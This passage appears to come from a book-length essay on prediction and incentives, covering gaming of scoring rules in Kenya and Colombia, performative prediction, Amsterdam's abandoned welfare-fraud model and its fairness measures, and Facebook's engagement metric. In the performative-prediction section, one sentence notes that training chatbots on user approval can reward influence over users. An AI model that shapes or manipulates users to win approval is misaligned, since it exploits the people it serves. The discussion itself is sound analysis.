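The robust rule was slightly worse than the ordinary rule when nobody had a reason to change and 13% better when everybody could see the weights. Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimated that it raised the robust rule's error by 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work that had tested such a rule on people who could manipulate it.

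The rules were poor predictors to start with, so the experiment provides limited evidence about lending. A dozen measures of phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical error was as large as the average payout of around $3. Each cell in the lower two rows of the table is also based on at most 252 weekly observations. The comparison between the rules is more convincing than the accuracy of either one.

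### What disclosure costs

Lenders and technology companies often say that they can't publish their rules because people would game them. The Kenyan results make it possible to estimate how much accuracy a designer loses by publishing. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues put the loss at 8% at most, by comparing the error of the robust rule when disclosed (4.31) with that of the ordinary rule when secret (4.00). But the robust rule also did better than the ordinary one when both were secret, with an error of 3.80, so disclosing it raised its error by about 13%. Both figures are well below 23%.

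Their method also lets a regulator estimate the loss before anyone publishes anything, since it needs only people's natural behaviour and their costs of changing it. In this case the estimated loss was 4%, and the actual loss was 8%. Where experiments are impractical, the researchers suggest asking experts, and they tested the idea by having 177 people guess how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by the guesses had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, although the guessers underestimated how hard manipulation was.

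The Nairobi experiment had the best possible conditions for keeping rules secret, because participants had little time to work them out. Hardt and colleagues point out that a real rule may leak and that outsiders can often infer it from the decisions it produces. Secrecy also doesn't stop people from trying to work out the rule. Participants who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes were too noisy to rule out chance.

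For the second Census of the Poor, which began in 2003, the Colombian government changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that documents manipulation by individuals in that census as well. The damage in the first census cannot simply be blamed on transparency, because the government had given the formula to the people who entered the data, which is different from publishing it and also checking the data. Camacho and Conover needed the formula themselves to detect the impossible scores. They also found a smaller cliff in municipalities with more newspaper readers and community organisations, although they describe that evidence as only suggestive.

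### Predictions that change the outcome

Many companies deal with gaming by retraining their models on newer data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in an example they chose to show how badly it can go. The ordinary rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded. Retraining on all the accumulated data took about a thousand rounds to get close to the robust rule's error of 1.94. When they retrained on only the latest data, the rule never stopped switching between high and low weights on the behaviour easiest to fake.

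Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study retraining in a more general setting, where acting on a prediction changes the data in any way at all. Gaming is a special case. In another, a bank predicts that an applicant will probably default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from using it. The model's real error, or *performative risk*, is

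$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single case $Z$. Since $\theta$ appears twice, a designer can reduce the error by making better predictions or by changing what there is to predict. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it alone. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest real error of all.

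Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can stand for the bank's applicants. Let $X$ be +1 for half of the applicants, who have savings, and −1 for the other half, who have none. Let $Y = 1$ mean that the applicant repays. The true probability and the model's prediction are

$$P(Y=1) = \tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X, \qquad f_\theta(X) = \tfrac12 + \theta X.$$

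Here $\mu$ is the difference that savings make on their own, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction affects repayment through the interest rate. Take $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A bank that treats everyone alike has $\theta = 0$ and sees 70% of savers and 30% of the others repay. It trains a model on these records and gets $\theta = 0.2$. Savers now pay lower rates and the others pay higher ones, so repayment moves to 75% and 25%, and the model is out of date. Each retraining sets the new $\theta$ to $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$, which gives 0.25, then 0.2625, and finally settles at

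$$\theta_{PS} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} = 0.267.$$

To find the lowest error, expand the expected squared error, which comes to

$$PR(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2.$$

This is smallest at $\theta_{PO} = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.4$.

| θ | Predicted repayment, savers / others | Actual repayment, savers / others | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 0.250 |
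| 0.2 | 70% / 30% | 75% / 25% | 0.190 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% / 23.3% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.179 |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | 0.170 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, while the optimal model's predictions are off by ten percentage points for each. The optimal model still has a lower error because its exaggerated predictions make repayment outcomes in each group more certain, and therefore easier to predict.

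Retraining settled quickly here because people responded mildly and smoothly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data, and that it can fail if any of these conditions is missing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a cutoff can easily violate the last condition. With the Sisbén cutoff, a tiny change in the weights could move a family's score from 47 to 48 and make the family lose its insurance.

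The stable point can also be a bad outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which it is close to the optimum, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to the available model with the highest error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that designers may still settle for stability because a stable model is easier to find and verify.

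### Lower error and more predictable people

In the table, the error falls with each row, while the repayment rate of applicants without savings drops steadily from 30% to 20%. Savers gain as much as the others lose, so the overall repayment rate stays at 50% even as the bank's model becomes more accurate. Applicants without savings do best under the bank that treats everyone alike, which has the largest error.

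A designer who measures success by prediction error would not notice this. It can also happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that minimizes performative risk will find the value 0.4 by itself. Perdomo and colleagues mention recommendations as another example, since they shape what people like and then what they consume. A feed could predict clicks better by learning a user's tastes or by narrowing them. Training chatbots on users' approval can similarly reward influence over the user.

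Checking predictions against outcomes doesn't reveal which of the two has happened. The stable model's predictions match outcomes perfectly, even though using it lowered repayment in one of its groups. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that the problem extends well beyond coins. It gives methods for finding predictors that influence outcomes and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the truth.

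There is less field evidence for this part of the theory than for gaming. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real data with simulated responses. The Nairobi experiment used real responses, but participants could change only their phone habits, and being classified as a high earner did not raise anyone's income. To measure its own $\varepsilon$, a bank would have to randomly offer similar applicants different interest rates and see who repaid.

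## Amsterdam's test of a welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam was open about Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer review, whereas the Colombian government had tried to protect its second poverty index by keeping the formula secret. Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam tested the model for bias, presented it to welfare recipients and gave its code to journalists, then ended the project after a live trial. The city took this care largely because of a national scandal over another benefit.

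### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted a "risk classification model" that scored childcare benefit applications and renewals by how likely they were to be inaccurate or fraudulent. The model learned its risk profiles partly from data. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), when the model selected parents, the authority suspended their payments and investigated them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty.

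In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully discriminated by using whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator. In December a parliamentary committee reported that officials had demanded repayment of whole years of benefits over small mistakes, and that ministers, parliament and the courts had failed the parents. The government resigned in January 2021. A more accurate model would have selected fewer blameless families, but anyone it selected would have faced the same harsh repayment rules.

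### What Smart Check predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home. According to a city adviser's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and the applicant may have to wait for money during the investigation. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first reading, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

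The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case was "investigation worthy". In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admits that this label left room for interpretation. Bagchi (2025) points out in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* that, according to the city's own documents, 95% of applications were unclear or incomplete. The label therefore can't have meant just any mistake, and staff had to decide which mistakes mattered. If they had misjudged one group more often than others, the model could learn their errors as facts about the applicants.

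The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses an applicant had on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. In its simplest form,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15}),$$

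where $p$ is the risk score and each $f$ is a curve learned from the data. Anyone can plot the curve for assets and see how much a given sum adds to the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for investigation. A flag didn't reject anyone, and staff still made the final decision.

### Four measures of fairness

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

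| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags, by all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, by all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, by all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, by applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The City of Amsterdam's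 *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) says that bias often comes from sensitive inputs such as age and gender, but leaving them out had not prevented bias in this model.

The measures disagree partly because the groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of applicants with a real problem. The table implies base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, based on city staff's judgments of who had a problem.

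| | Group A | Group B | Group B, stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With a real problem | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Rightly flagged | 15 | 30 | 24 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| False positive share | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 17% | 8% |

In the first two columns, the model finds three quarters of the real problems in each group, and its flags are equally reliable in both. But a blameless person in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. A stricter cutoff for group B equalises the false positive share, the city's measure, but it makes flags less reliable for group A than for group B, and the model misses 16 real problems in group B instead of 10. A blameless person in group B is still somewhat more likely to be flagged, because both groups have five wrong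 flags and group B has fewer blameless people.

Let $s$ be the share of a group that the model flags, $d$ its false discovery rate, $r$ its false positive rate and $b$ its base rate. Then

$$s\,d = (1-b)\,r,$$

since both sides equal the false positive share. If two groups match on $s$, $d$ and $r$, they must also have the same base rate, unless the model makes no wrong flags at all. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The equation doesn't prove that, because a badly biased model can improve on several measures before it reaches the limit. In Amsterdam, though, the conflict was real: the city's correction narrowed the gap in wrong flags and widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also left full-time parents, whom the model already flagged wrongly more often than other applicants, further behind.

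### A correction fitted to old records

The correction was *reweighting*, which makes some training records count for more than others. The city gave extra weight to investigation-worthy cases with a Western nationality and to unproblematic cases with a non-Western one, and less weight to the other two combinations. In the usual version of the method, a record from group $g$ with label $y$ gets the weight

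$$w = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}.$$

For groups A and B above, each of the 20 real problems in A counts 1.5 times and each of the 40 in B counts 0.75 times, so each group appears to have 30. This makes the model less likely to treat features common in group B as signs of a problem. With this weighting, Western and non-Western applicants in Amsterdam's old applications had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

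However, the weights balance only one particular set of records. Suppose the corrected model relies mainly on whether somebody has claimed benefits before, and the old records contain five blameless people with an earlier claim in each group. If next summer's applicants include eight such people in group A and four in group B, the unchanged model will wrongly flag eight people in A and four in B. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a 2020 study at the city that had already found that such methods don't always work as promised, with much depending on the quality of the original data.

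Amsterdam's training data were also unlike its ordinary applicants, since they came from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that the real base rate was 7%, the rate in training was 50% and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to odds of

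$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096,$$

or a probability of about 9%. The 7% is only what caseworkers flagged, so the true figure could be quite different, but a model trained this way will tend to flag too many people.

### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023 the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, and the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, to April to July. Investigations mostly increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cutoff was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain:

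| | Nationality with more wrong flags | Sex with more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, old applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot, but some of that gap may be due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and 15% of all applicants were wrongly flagged (both figures are invented), about 132 women and 108 men would have received wrong flags. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

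The city's choice of measure may also explain some of the gap. If an official picked 30 people at random from each of the invented groups, 24 of the flags in group A would be wrong but only 18 in group B, where real problems are more common. Random selection is therefore biased against group A when judged by the false positive share. So if non-Dutch applicants had the higher base rate, an even-handed process would give Dutch applicants more wrong flags, as both the caseworkers and the pilot did. Nobody can say how much of the gap this explains, because the base rates depend on the city's uncertain labels.

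The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because accounts of the pilot conflict. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Lighthouse Reports' own check of the model was limited because privacy law kept applicants' records inside the city. It sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

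Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. A few months later he told the city council that he would have found a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm "very difficult to justify". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

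Smart Check failed by its own measures. It might have done better with a higher cutoff and a longer trial, so the pilot doesn't rule out that such a model could pass.

### What welfare recipients said

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had objected to the model long before anyone knew those results. City staff first showed the council the plan in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

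The city went ahead anyway. De Koning later said that the whole council would never have supported the idea, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the argument about proportion. The two sides were also counting different things. The council's 3% refers to fraud, the city's label covers cases worth a closer look, and the 95% in the city's documents refers to forms with something unclear or missing.

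Bagchi asks why the city didn't start by improving the form if nearly every form is unclear or incomplete, and suggests that it might then have needed no algorithm. Advocates for recipients were more concerned that benefits lagged behind the cost of living and that recipients had to document every change in their lives. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

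These objections would apply to an accurate and unbiased model too. A correct flag helps an applicant if it leads someone to fix a mistake before it becomes a debt, but harms the applicant if it leads mainly to delay and punishment. A city spokesperson said national law obliges municipalities to punish. The bias tests counted wrong flags, so they couldn't show whether correct flags helped or harmed applicants. Better procedures might not persuade recipients to accept such a model. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in such systems only slightly, and the people affected still rejected them.

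### The case against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a general case against systems of this kind in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them on that basis. Developers defend these systems as accurate, efficient and fair. The argument has seven premises, most of which can be compared with what happened in Amsterdam:

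| Premise | Amsterdam |
|---|---|
| A good prediction need not lead to a good decision | Nobody showed that investigating the right people kept them out of debt |
| The label rarely matches what the institution cares about | Staff judgements stood in for serious errors |
| Training data differ from the cases the model will meet | Over half of training cases were investigation worthy |
| Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately | The model did no better than caseworkers |
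| Technical fixes don't remove unequal performance between groups | The correction held on old records but not in the pilot |
| A real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings | The pilot didn't test this |
| People change their behaviour in response to the model | The pilot was too short to tell |

Wang and her co-authors argue that these flaws recur across very different uses and are hard to remove by redesigning a system. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone deploys it, rather than critics having to prove that it is.

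Smart Check does not fully fit the definition, because the model estimated whether an application already contained a problem, which an investigator could check that week. The fourth premise, about the limits of predicting people's futures, therefore has less force here. The poor accuracy could equally have come from the label or the cutoff. The case supports the third and fifth premises much more strongly, because the city took the problems they describe seriously and still ran into them.

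The best reply is that the alternatives make mistakes too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant a return to caseworkers, whose judgements the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. City leaders had agreed in the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), their answer to a report by the municipal audit office, that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and said her group had always said so.

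This reply shows that bias alone isn't enough to reject a model. But it doesn't justify using Smart Check, which cost money, increased investigations and found problems no better than caseworkers did. If the burden of proof lies with the developer, the model has to do better than caseworkers.

Random checks would treat blameless people in every group alike, but they are an inefficient way to find fraud. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 random checks will fall on people who have committed no fraud. Random checks are more useful for measurement, because a modest sample would show how common real problems are among people nobody suspected, which can't be learned from the caseworkers' records or the model's flags. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council after the pilot, Groot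 Wassink conceded that the city can't prevent all bias among its staff and announced a trial that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. The city also promised a report on its caseworkers' bias, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### European practice since 2025

Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. In September 2025 the city's register listed Smart Check as out of use, but still included claims from before the pilot that it treated groups more equally and judged applications better than staff. In France, campaigners were taking the national welfare authority to court in 2025 over an algorithm they say discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

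Other Dutch cities continue to use algorithms for enforcement. Bagchi, working for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, asked the ten largest municipalities for their risk assessments of algorithms used since 2022, and could analyse documents from only four. The documents covered 11 systems, seven for finding rule-breaking and four for offering help. Most applied simple rules, such as listing everyone whose assets exceed the legal limit, and none made decisions without a human. The national register held 1,074 algorithms in September 2025, but registration is voluntary. Breda had registered none, even though it had earlier searched poor neighbourhoods for fraud without a legal basis. Bagchi wants registration to be compulsory.

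The legal basis for such systems was often weak elsewhere too. For Smart Check, Amsterdam relied on a general duty to examine whether benefits are lawful, and admitted that the law describes this duty only in outline. Systems that offer help can have the same problem. In notes on DIAfragma, a project against poverty, Amsterdam's officials wrote that they were giving up some privacy for people's financial security and were still looking for a legal basis.

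## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric

At the end of 2017, Facebook put together the first version of a new ranking metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month. Within weeks, the company was using it to choose posts for billions of people. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its fraud model for about four years and then dropped it. Much of what outsiders know about MSI comes from Frances Haugen, a former employee who gave American authorities more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the ones that have since become public.

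### The problem Facebook wanted to fix

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He cited research suggesting that passive viewing on Facebook, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he said he expected the change to reduce time on the site. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, also presented the aim as more connection and less solitary consumption in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018), and he told CNN that the company had been slightly overvaluing time spent. Facebook was therefore replacing one proxy with another that it believed was closer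 to the goal.

The company also wanted to stop a decline in user activity, a reason it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, describe internal memos about a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. People had also been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff never fully worked out why, but they feared that users might eventually leave. A metric that rewards conversation could serve both aims if the conversations are good for people, but a long quarrel in the comments increases activity without benefiting them.

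### How the metric was built

A staff note from December 2017 explains where the weights came from. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than about how they responded. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

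The company also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly measured how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, rather than how much it meant to them. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, also pointed out that the note doesn't mention any survey questions about the content of posts or comments.

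These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies, but the two accounts otherwise agree. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare was significant if it had a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

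To rank posts, the system had to predict these interactions, much as X's formula does with its weighted probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example compares two invented posts after the same number of people have seen them. Ana has shared photographs of her first vegetable harvest with her friends, and someone in a town group has attacked the council's new parking charges.

| Interaction | Points each | Harvest: number | Harvest: points | Parking: number | Parking: points |
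|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| "Love" or "angry" reactions | 5 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Comments of five words or more | 30 | 4 | 120 | 25 | 750 |
| Total | | | 340 | | 1,030 |

If Ana's friends count in full and the people arguing about parking are members of the same group, Ana's post scores 340 and the parking post scores 515. If the people arguing are all strangers to each other, the parking post's score drops to 309, slightly below Ana's. The multiplier works as its designers hoped only in the second case. Nearly three quarters of the parking post's points come from long comments, and the formula gives "thank you so much for this" the same 30 points as a five-word insult.

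The system also gave credit for what might happen after a reshare. Staff called this "downstream MSI". A post became more likely to appear in a user's feed if the algorithm predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In a simplified form, the value of showing a post to one user is

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\text{points from this user}] + P(\text{reshare}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{points further down the chain}].$$

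Suppose each post would bring 1 point from the user directly, and a reshare would bring 40 more from other people. If the user has a 0.2% chance of resharing the harvest post and a 3% chance of resharing the parking charges post, the harvest post scores 1.08 and the parking post scores 2.2. The user is equally interested in both, but the parking post scores about twice as high because it is more likely to be reshared and earn points from other people.

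### Early results

The change worked by most of Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But many users said in repeated surveys that summer that their feeds had become worse.

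The evidence on time spent is inconsistent. Facebook had reported a fall by the end of January 2018 (Huddleston, 2018, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*), and the memos that Hagey and Horwitz read also describe a decline. But a November 2019 research note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the things MSI increased. Both could be true if people spent less time on Facebook overall but more time in the feed.

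The benefits also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that the metric was reducing daily users on Android phones in India, and by September the company was mixing more video into feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for the metric no longer increased how often people opened Facebook.

### Publishers and parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that divisive material was doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

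Peretti had a commercial grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so Facebook staff checked his claim. That November they found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, as did links from 13 other popular publishers and sites. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since a shocking story can draw both. Still, a publisher looking at its own numbers would have seen a reason to provoke people.

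European political parties gave Facebook researchers a similar account, which the researchers wrote up in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. In the earlier taxonomy this is adversarial Goodhart, though nobody had to falsify anything, since the comments on negative posts were real.

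Parties also have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks. A Washington Post report, reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021), compared the Polish parties' complaints with public data. Dominik Batorski, founder of an analytics firm, found that negative posts from the major parties were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, as the parties had said. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, seems to have become more negative in 2015, after it lost elections and before the change. Law and Justice, the other, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski's data cover only official pages, and he said much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere.

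In the United States, researchers found that engagement with local Republican groups rose sharply after the change, even though Democratic groups posted more often (Engadget, *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*). That finding is consistent with the new weights changing who got attention, but it doesn't show that the Republican posts were angrier or that anybody changed their behaviour.

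### The angry reaction falls to zero

Facebook's staff had a more direct way to study anger, because users could click on it. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation, trace the weight of the "angry" emoji:

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 |
| Around the end of September 2020 | 0 |

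Facebook originally gave reactions more weight than likes because a reaction takes slightly more effort, so the post must have made more of an impression. One employee warned early on that this could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed a lower weight for angry reactions that year, but managers rejected treating emotions differently. Some employees also defended anger as a normal emotion that protest movements may need.

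Other research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, and this helped settle the argument. When the company discussed whether to set the weight at 0 or 0.5, staff asked the communications department which figure would be easier to defend in public. After the company set it to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

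The steady activity is unsurprising, because angry reactions were rare. A 2020 document lists 429 million a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three reactions. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts, so setting their weight to zero does little to posts that score through arguments in the comments. With "angry" at zero, "love" at its new value of two and long comments still at 30, the parking post would still outscore Ana's harvest post, 415 to 280, nearly the same ratio as before.

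Two other faults came from how the scores were calculated. A short comment was worth 15 likes, so people could push a post up by commenting with a single full stop, until Facebook stopped counting one-character comments in 2020. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post they classified as harmful. That would push an ordinary post far down the feed, but a post that started with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top. The halving rule was presumably designed for ordinary posts, so its failure at extreme scores is close to extremal Goodhart.

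### Limits for civic and health posts

The credit for onward sharing, called downstream MSI, was harder to remove. Company researchers found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and early tests suggested that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. It also made changes in a few countries at risk of violence, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. An internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long test in at-risk countries that compared removing downstream credit for shares with limiting how fast and how far posts could be reshared.

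In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to tests but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced the metric to represent interactions that were good for people, but by this point a fall in the metric was a reason to reject a change even if the lost interactions were harmful. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

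### Meta's account

Facebook disputes much of this interpretation. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She also said the company ran three tests on a subset of users before the launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that a team works to find and reduce the damage. Zuckerberg has called it illogical to suggest that Facebook promotes anger for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content.

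Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from autumn 2021, makes the fullest defence of the company. It argues that American polarisation began to rise decades before social media, that it has fallen in some countries where many people use Facebook, and that polarising material also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank anything. The memo concedes that the 2018 change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but describes the research behind the change as sound.

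These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. They don't address the narrower complaint from Facebook's own researchers, that the weights gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material. That could be true even if American polarisation had never risen.

### The 2020 election experiments

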